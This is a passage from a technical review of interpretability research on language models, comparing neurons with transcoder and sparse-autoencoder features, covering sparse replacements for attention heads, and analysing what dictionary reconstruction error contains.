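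Many features may likewise pick out one of a neuron's several meanings. When a feature in the smaller Gemma Scope transcoder is active, its closest neuron is among the 128 strongest in the layer 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a transcoder in which each feature could be active only if its assigned neuron was among the strongest. This constraint raised the unexplained variance by only 2.6 percentage points. If features mostly divide up the activity of single neurons, one feature replaces one neuron on a given prompt, and a circuit that covers many prompts needs more features than neurons.

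### How readable the weaker units are

Splitting a neuron's meanings into separate features matters most when the neuron is only moderately active. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by showing a language model ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asking which unit a further excerpt belongs to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations.

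Transcoder features are a demanding standard to compare neurons against. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found them significantly more interpretable than SAE features trained on the same model and data. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) report in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that many SAE features make sense only at high activation strengths, a weakness they share with neurons to some degree. Forcing every feature to be either fully on or off made the features more interpretable but increased the reconstruction error.

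Part of the advantage of transcoders may come from leaving out weak activity. Neuron features are active only about a third as often as the neurons they match, even when a neuron counts as active only if it is among the 32 strongest. Since small contributions often come from weakly active units, a tail of features could be easier to read than an equally long tail of neurons. But whatever the transcoder leaves out goes into the error, where it can't be read.

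### Addition with 28 neurons or 87 features

One case study counts both neurons and transcoder features for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues had traced this behaviour to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write to a 16-dimensional subspace that carries the result. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same selection rule to three transcoders for that layer, counting a unit if at least 0.4 of the length of its output vector lay in the subspace. The rule selected 48, 50 and 87 features, so each transcoder needed more units than the original layer.

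For the transcoder with 87, they then removed different groups and measured how often the model still added correctly.

| Units removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| All 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that closely match a neuron's output | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

The features did slightly less damage than the neurons, even though there were three times as many of them. For this behaviour, the transcoder had mostly copied the neurons, sometimes more than once, rather than merging them into larger units.

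Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 features as artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no effect and only ten of them were active on the addition prompts. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%. They seem to contribute to the result, and the model can do without them only while the stronger features are in place. A ranking by individual effect would put them last, and a small circuit would leave them out.

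## Attention heads and their sparse replacements

An attribution graph built from transcoders has no nodes for attention heads. A feature at one token can affect a feature at a later token only through heads, and the graph sums all these routes into a single edge. The node count therefore omits the heads, even though the model still uses just as many of them.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

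A head does two separate jobs. For the token at position q, it gives a score to that position and to every earlier one. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the score for position k is

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and the matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights A(q, k), which are positive and sum to 1. The head then adds

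Σ_k A(q, k) W_OV x_k

to the stream at position q, where W_OV combines its value and output weights. The query and key weights determine where the head attends, and the value and output weights determine what it moves from there.

Suppose a head gives the token "Sally" a weight of 0.8. If that weight stays fixed, doubling a feature on "Sally" doubles what the head moves from that feature. In the real model, doubling the feature might also change the 0.8. Freezing the weights prevents this, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that, for any one input, the value and output side then forms a strictly linear graph with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention for the same reason, and Hanna and Ameisen still did so in 2026. A graph made this way shows what the head moved but not why the weight was 0.8.

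### Two answers that depend on attention

For some prompts, an attribution graph leaves out the interesting part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier token connect directly to features that promote "Sally" at the end. This shows that the model says "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but so did every other word in the prompt, and the graph doesn't explain why the model chose "Sally" over them.

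The older account, based on induction heads, explains more than Ameisen and colleagues' method does because it includes the step that picks out "Sally". An earlier head adds information at "Sally" that "Aunt" came before it, and an induction head at the second "Aunt" uses that information to attend to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a regression in this respect, though Redwood Research's test showed that the induction-head account is also incomplete.

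Ameisen and colleagues' other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but it leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Looking further by hand, they found three features that seem to be active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

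Graph completeness and the replacement score don't detect this kind of gap because both take the attention weights as given. A path from the token "Sally" through features to the output therefore counts as fully explained.

### How many heads one edge can contain

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, counted the heads that contribute to individual edges. They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for GPT-2 small and for a copy of it with much sparser attention. For each edge, they measured how much of its weight depends on paths through a given head.

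In the feature graph for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the output "small". In the ordinary model, more than 40 of the 144 heads are needed to account for 80% of that connection. This count may be somewhat high, because a path through two heads counts towards both, but the connection still depends on many heads that each contribute a little.

They made the second copy by giving each head a switch for every pair of tokens and continuing training, with a penalty on the number of open switches and a limit on the model's loss. The loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50, while the share of open switches fell to 0.22%, or fewer than ten token pairs per head on a 64-token text. In this copy, five heads account for 80% of the edge from "large" to "small". Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary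 model, and 16.1 times fewer combinations of a head and a token pair.

The sparse models also had smaller circuits of heads. On a prompt that requires copying a sequence of letters, recovering 90% of the model's preference for the right letter took 61 heads in the ordinary model and nine in the sparse one. Across the other tasks, which included some for a model with 7 billion parameters, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. Much of the attention tail is therefore unnecessary for performing well, as Elimadi's results with an adversarially trained model also suggested. But the ordinary model uses those heads, so an explanation of it has to include them.

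### Autoencoders on attention outputs

Learned units might merge those heads without retraining the model. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector and trained SAEs on it, so one feature could combine several heads. In GPT-2 small, replacing one attention layer's output with its SAE reconstruction recovered 76–99% of the loss. On this scale, 0% is as bad as deleting the layer's output and 100% means no damage.

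The features did not reduce the number of units. Summing the averages over the 12 layers gives about 192 active features per token, compared with 144 heads. But features are more specific than heads. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features most closely tied to each head and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. They estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two unrelated jobs.

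This extra detail answered a question about the Mary-and-John task. Wang and colleagues had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they had not identified what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues removed one layer's features one at a time and found three whose removal had a noticeable effect. All three seemed to respond to whether the repeated name had come before or after "and". To test this without SAEs, they replaced the signal with one from a prompt that had different names and extra filler text but the same order around "and". This preserved 93% of the difference between the two names' logits, compared with 43% when the signal came from a prompt that changed only "and" to "alongside".

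The features made the circuit easier to understand, but the experiment doesn't show whether they made it smaller. It removed features from an otherwise complete model, and nobody rebuilt the behaviour from attention features alone to compare with the 26 heads.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, report preliminary work at Anthropic that added attention features to CLT graphs. The graphs then showed the layer and position at which attention acted. The gain was smaller than they had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. Attention features also added more error. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found that errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. They give no figures, but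 replacing heads with features here moved much of the computation into the reconstruction error.

### Sparse replacements for the heads

Jermyn and colleagues also built an attention counterpart to the transcoder, the *multi-token transcoder*. Each feature reads from one token and writes to another through a learned mixture of the layer's own attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that many of the units in attention are spread over several heads. But the experiment compared two kinds of feature, so it doesn't show that either kind needs fewer units than the heads do.

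Some of these units may also span layers. An SAE trained jointly on two layers that both contain clear induction heads needed about half as many active features as separate SAEs for each layer. A feature that spans layers could hide a step between them, as in cross-layer transcoders.

Multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the patterns as well. Its method, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), trains thousands of small heads to predict an attention layer's output from its input. Each small head reads a single number from every token it attends to and writes along a single direction. Only the most active heads contribute at each token.

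| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Lorsa heads active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

As with error nodes, whether Lorsa makes the layer smaller depends on what counts as one unit. Lorsa gives the layer four or five times as many nodes. But a Lorsa head writes in only one direction, while an original head can write in 64 independent directions in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama. If we count directions, the total falls from 768 to 64 in Pythia and from 4,096 to 128 in Llama. Lorsa also leaves an error of its own, about 11% of the variance in one set of tests.

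Lorsa heads merge original heads only to a limited extent. In Pythia-160M, about half of them get at least 90% of their output from a single original head, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and the rest need more. These figures come from the paper's appendix; in the main text, only about a quarter of the units are spread over several heads. Lorsa also works on one layer at a time, so it can't merge heads from different layers. Units like these would probably only slightly shorten a tail of 40 heads spread throughout the model.

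Sparse replacements for attention heads sometimes add parts to a circuit. When Llama 3.1 8B reads "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Another three heads carry the second number. Each head has a clear meaning, but it takes three of them to represent one number.

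Lorsa doesn't fully solve the problem of where heads attend, either. The small heads still share query and key weights in groups, because giving each head its own simpler weights made the reconstruction much worse. He et al. also looked for Lorsa heads that work together as in induction, where one head's output determines where another attends, but found none in early attempts. The ICLR 2026 version reports clean circuits in a toy transformer with every part made sparse.

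A *complete replacement model* combines Lorsa with transcoders to give both attention and the MLPs sparse units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, using units that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released in April 2026. Attention units are now nodes, each with a list of the features that contributed most to its attention, singly and in pairs. The description gives no reconstruction errors or replacement scores and no comparison with the original heads. A replacement score would be hard to compare with one from a CLT graph, because CLT graphs take attention from the model itself and have no attention errors.

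### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues keep the original heads and explain their scores. They train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and write each stream vector as a sum of features, a constant and an error. Substituting these sums into the score gives one term for every pair of features:

fᵢ(x_q) fⱼ(x_k) · vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ

Here fᵢ is the activation of a feature at the query position, fⱼ is the activation of a feature at the key position, and vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of those features. The remaining terms involve the constants and errors.

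Attention scores depend on pairs of features, so the number of candidates grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. A ten-token prompt has 55 pairs of tokens, which gives about 79 million feature pairs in a model with 144 heads. Errors also multiply, so if features account for 90% of what a head reads at each position, pairs of features account for only 81% of the score.

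Kamath and colleagues avoid checking most of these terms by first calculating how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, then listing the largest terms for only the important heads. They also use SAEs at every layer to limit the number of terms. Between neighbouring layers, each route uses at most one head, whereas the number of possible routes through heads between transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. With SAEs, however, edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear.

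The method supplies the missing step in the "Aunt Sally" example. At the second "Aunt", the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from these heads' input at "Sally", the model gave generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

For this test, the researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending, as the backup heads do in the Mary-and-John circuit. If so, part of the attention tail consists of heads that matter only when others fail.

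The evidence on whether a few pairs dominate is mixed. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue", at least two unrelated pairs of features help the model find "Sue". One pair matches "Mary" with the token after an earlier "Mary", and the other matches two features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, because several other kinds of pair also contribute. They don't report how much of a score comes from the top pairs.

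Jermyn and colleagues trained matched pairs of query and key features to reproduce attention patterns. About 1,000 pairs, all related to induction, accounted for nearly all of what the method reconstructed, and adding more barely helped. But much of the attention pattern was still missing, and the normalised error stayed above about 0.25 with a reasonable number of active pairs. They suspect that single directions are too narrow to capture these patterns. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead use small subspaces, each holding a group of related directions. They found interpretable ones in large language models, including some for categories of meaning.

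Explaining attention can also show that individual heads matter. Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when the colour is red. The features on "banana" that feed into the answer don't make clear why it changes, but one set of heads attends to "banana" and carries their effect when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Scaling the output of one such head reversed the answer. A graph that adds all the heads together wouldn't show this difference.

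The important heads in the multiple-choice question tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's choice accordingly. Kamath and colleagues then tried to find out how the model recognises 1945 as correct. The graph suggested that the model combines features for the year with features for the end of the war, but they couldn't trace the mechanism further because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

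## What the reconstruction error contains

Kamath and colleagues traced how Haiku recognises 1945 as the right answer, and the trace ended at error nodes. How much larger the full circuit would be depends on what these nodes contain. If the error consists of features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, a larger dictionary would replace the error node with more feature nodes, which would be readable. The error may instead come from encoding mistakes, such as giving the wrong strength to a feature already in the dictionary. A better encoder could then remove the error without adding any nodes. Or the activations may contain something that no small set of features describes, in which case the error node would remain however large the dictionary gets.

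### Error falls towards a floor

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how the error changes as the dictionary grows. They trained SAEs on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, keeping only the k most active features at each token. The share of variance that these SAEs missed followed the formula

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

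where n is the number of features in the dictionary. The first term shrinks as n grows. The second doesn't contain n, so for a given k it is a floor that the error approaches but never goes below. Putting numbers into the formula gives these values:

| Active features per token (k) | Features in the dictionary (n) | Error that shrinks with n | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32,768 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
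| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 32,768 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 0.05 | 0.18 |

With 16.8 million features, the floor makes up two-thirds of the error at k = 32 and about three-quarters at k = 128. By the same formula, halving the rest of the error takes about 71 times as many features at k = 32 and 23 times as many at k = 128.

Error of this size makes the model substantially worse. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on the percentage scale that Kissane and colleagues used for attention layers. For this SAE, 0% is the loss with the whole residual stream set to zero, which is so high that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

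Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor in the error, and suggest that part of the activations may be unstructured noise. They also trained SAEs on pure noise, as Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Geometric Wall*. A tenfold increase in features cut the error on noise by about 9%, compared with 45% for activations from GPT-2 small. The error on a mixture of structure and noise would therefore fall steeply at first as features are added, then look almost flat.

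The formula can't hold for dictionaries of every size, though, so the almost flat curve isn't a true floor. It is better understood as a description of dictionaries small enough to train. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation vector. Such a dictionary would have zero error with one active feature per token, but it would explain nothing.

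### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used linear regression to study what the error contains. They looked for the matrix b that best predicts the error ε(x) from the original activation x, which splits the error into two parts:

ε(x) = b·x + r(x)

Here b·x is the *linear error*, and the remainder r(x) is the *nonlinear error*. Public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B were tested on about 247,000 activations, with 150,000 used to fit the regression and the rest to test it.

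Missing features should show up mostly in the linear error, and encoding mistakes mostly in the nonlinear error. Suppose x = 3A + 2B, where A and B are directions at right angles, and the dictionary has a feature for A but none for B. The error is 2B, and a matrix that picks out the B direction predicts it exactly from x. If the dictionary has both features, but the encoder overestimates A on some inputs and underestimates it on others depending on what else is active, no single matrix can reproduce the error.

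The regression predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. It predicted less for wider SAEs and for those with more active features, which would make sense if these SAEs have fewer features left to learn.

Engels and colleagues also predicted the squared length of the error with a linear function of x, which explained 70–95% of the variance. Missing features could account for this too. If B is missing and always has a strength of 2 when active, and C is missing and always has a strength of 3, they add 4 and 9 to the squared length. The dot product of x with 2B + 3C gives the same amounts. The result shows that we can predict from the activation how badly the SAE will do on a token, but it doesn't show what the SAE missed.

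The most important result for the tail is that, in the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Almost all the improvement came from a reduction in the linear error. In the other layers tested, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though there were few SAEs to compare.

For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with about 60 active features per token, Engels and colleagues fit the unexplained variance with

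0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of features. At about 16,000 features this comes to 0.31, and the linear and nonlinear errors of that SAE are about equal in size. These figures allow a rough division of the error:

| Part of the error | Share of the activation's variance | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, and shrinks with a larger dictionary | 0.13 | 40% |
| Linear, but stays at any width | 0.03 | 10% |
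| Nonlinear | 0.15 | 50% |

On this estimate, about 40% of the error appears to come from a tail of features the dictionary has not yet learned. Each tenfold increase in dictionary size only halves this part. The other 60% would remain at any dictionary size. Both figures assume that the trends continue well beyond the largest dictionary, which has about a million features.

Larger dictionaries also mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted much of the variation in a larger SAE's error by multiplying a small SAE's error at each token by one fixed number. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same at each token. If error nodes dominate the graph for a prompt, a bigger dictionary of the same kind will probably reduce them less than its average error suggests.

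### Whether the two parts really differ

Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error to find out whether the linear part contains more unlearned features. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error. Features from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test than those from the nonlinear error.

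Both differences are in the expected direction, but small. If the linear error were mainly a sum of ordinary features, we might expect a new SAE to capture much more than 46% of it. The missing features may be too rare for a dictionary of that size to learn, or the linear error may contain much besides features. Engels and colleagues suspect that it includes some dense structure, meaning structure that a sparse sum of directions can't represent.

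The nonlinear error also affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the SAE's output, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part helped perhaps slightly more than its size would suggest. A circuit without the nonlinear error would therefore lack something that the model's later layers use.

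"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" suggests that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE's own mistakes. One test kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best features and strengths on each input. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. So if the SAE is at fault, the cause is more likely to be the directions it learned than how it chooses among them. Splitting and absorption could both cause such error, because they give the dictionary directions that don't match the model's own.

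The 40–10–50 split also depends on the assumption that the model's true features resemble the ones SAEs find. Engels and colleagues tested their method for estimating the split on artificial activations, where they controlled the amount of dense structure and the number of mistakes. When they built the activations from an SAE's own features, their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. When they built them from random vectors, the method failed even with no added noise.

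Error nodes in an attribution graph have no inputs, but the SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's components predicted up to about 10% of the error at layer 20. Researchers could trace that part of the error further back, but about 90% would remain unexplained.

### How firm the floor is

Zaher and colleagues tested whether the same scaling law holds across layers, using 844 public SAEs from Gemma Scope that cover all 68 layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most layers have SAEs in only two dictionary sizes, which is too few to tell a floor from a slow decline, so they could estimate a floor at only six layers.

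The error floor was higher where activations had a higher *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways nearby activations vary, and a higher *curvature*, how far they bend away from a flat sheet. This ordering is weak evidence because it covers only three layers per model. Zaher and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature they could vary separately. Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature better predicted the error left at the largest dictionary size. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

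Curvature can produce both error and extra features. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as an angle on a circle, and the SAE may use only one feature at a time. With eight evenly spaced features, the SAE misses about 5% of the variance. With sixteen, it misses about 1.3%. Adding features keeps reducing the error, but it divides a single quantity among more of them. Each feature covers a smaller arc, so a circuit that must work for every day needs many of them. If two features could be active together, four could describe the circle exactly.

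In this example, the error can be made arbitrarily small. Gao and colleagues' dictionary with a feature for every possible vector is a counterexample to the argument in Zaher and colleagues' appendix that curvature leaves some error even in an infinite dictionary if few features are active. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues claim only that wider dictionaries reduce this error slowly over the sizes anyone can train.

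Zaher and colleagues note that the training budget for the Gemma Scope SAEs grew more slowly than the dictionaries did, so the widest SAEs are the furthest from fully trained. Incomplete training may therefore cause some of the apparent floor. This also affects Engels and colleagues' fit, which uses SAEs from the same collection. It doesn't affect Gao and colleagues' formula, because they fit it to SAEs trained until the error stopped improving.

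An SAE can also have a low reconstruction error and still miss many features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features, the most frequent ones. If language models are similar, the missing variance could contain very many rare features, which would matter most for circuits that cover many prompts.

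### Comparing the error with random noise

Engels and colleagues also discuss a puzzling 2024 result from Wes Gurnee. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either SAE reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original activations, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The gap in the residual stream persisted when he replaced the activation at just one token, so errors adding up over the text don't fully explain it.

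Gurnee's conclusion that the errors are pathological depends on how he chose the random vectors he compared them with. His were equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and the model may be nearly insensitive to many of the directions with little variation. Random vectors would then put much of their length into directions that make little difference to the model, whereas SAE errors probably lie more in directions it uses.

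Lee and Heimersheim replied later that year in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, using random directions that follow the same pattern of variation as real activations. Compared with this baseline, SAE errors no longer had an unusually large effect. They also found a flaw in an earlier baseline of this kind, which subtracted the original activation to get its random direction, so the direction wasn't independent of that activation.

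The replies remove the reason to think that SAEs make an especially damaging kind of mistake, but the errors still do the damage that Gurnee measured. An error about as harmful as a realistic random change could consist of missing features, encoding mistakes or dense structure, so this comparison can't show which of them it contains.

### Error nodes inside circuits

The studies so far average over ordinary text. For a particular behaviour, the error matters if it carries information that the behaviour needs. The LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines this for verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B, using Marks and colleagues' method and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The most important error nodes were in the residual stream at the last word before the verb. Replacing their values with those from the paired sentence, whose subject has the other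 number, pushed the model towards the other verb form. These errors therefore differ between singular and plural subjects in a way the model uses.

The post hypothesizes that the errors hold intermediate steps that later layers need to compute the features in the circuit. For instance, several layers may build one feature together, so an SAE trained on a single layer captures only an incomplete version of it. The error nodes would then be a hidden part of the tail.

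A simpler possibility is that the dictionary has the right features but the SAE underestimates their strength. If an SAE always gives its "plural subject" feature 90% of the right strength, the error contains the other 10%, and swapping the error will also favour the other verb. Correcting the strength would then remove the error without adding a node. A commenter on the post suggested splitting the error nodes with Engels and colleagues' regression to see which part matters. The project had not yet done this. It would be a good test, though a constant underestimate like the one above would also count as linear error.

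Error nodes can also dominate a graph. Anthropic's researchers give the example of a deliberately obfuscated request, where nearly all the nodes over the prompt are error nodes. Text like this is rare in the data used to train dictionaries, so the features needed to represent it may be missing. The graph can still show some of what happens near the output, but almost nothing about how the model reads the request.

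Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, put known content into the error by editing single facts in the weights of Gemma-2-2B, for example so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then built attribution graphs for the original and edited models with the same public cross-layer transcoder, which had learned its 426,000 features from the original. Over 20 edits, they compared prompts about the edited fact with prompts about related, unedited facts.

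| Prompts | Median fall in replacement score | Median fall in graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| About the edited fact | about 0.3 | about 0.06 |
| About related, unedited facts | almost none | almost none |

The error nodes contained most of the new fact. Most steps in the graph were still well explained, so completeness barely changed, but the errors interrupted many of the full paths counted in the replacement score. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score even when the error contains what a researcher wants to understand.

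Friedman and Song tried to repair the transcoder by training it further on the edited model's activations, but the replacement score didn't recover. This is weak evidence that the new fact can't become a feature, because the extra training used general encyclopedia text, where the edited fact would seldom come up. An artificial edit may also change the weights in ways that ordinary learning doesn't. Still, the experiment shows that knowledge in the model's weights can barely appear in a graph if the dictionary was trained without it.

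### What circuits leave out on particular prompts

Some of what a small feature circuit leaves out is in features that matter on only some prompts, rather than in the reconstruction error. An experiment on Gemma-2-2B asked the model for the first letter of a word, using only words where the answer was "E", and examined a layer-5 SAE with about 16,000 features. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features had attribution scores about ten times higher than any other, so a small circuit would naturally consist of those two. But on about 20% of the prompts, a different feature had the highest score.

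Only 6% of these other features had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of the main two, compared with nearly a quarter of all the features in the dictionary, so they were not near-copies. They may be backups that take over when the main features are inactive, or features for particular words that have absorbed the main features' role. The experiment ranked features by a gradient estimate and didn't ablate them, so it doesn't show how often the two-feature circuit would give the wrong letter.

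The agreement circuits have a similar problem. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.83 when faithfulness was calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Prompts where the model barely preferred the right verb distorted this mean, because for them the formula divides by a number close to zero. On the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts where the model was confident, the mean was only 0.53. Even that mean didn't describe a typical prompt, since the circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

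A low-ranked node may therefore contribute a little on every prompt, or it may be essential on a few prompts and inactive on the others. Both kinds of node have a small average effect, so neither a ranking by average effect nor a curve of mean faithfulness shows which kind a node is.
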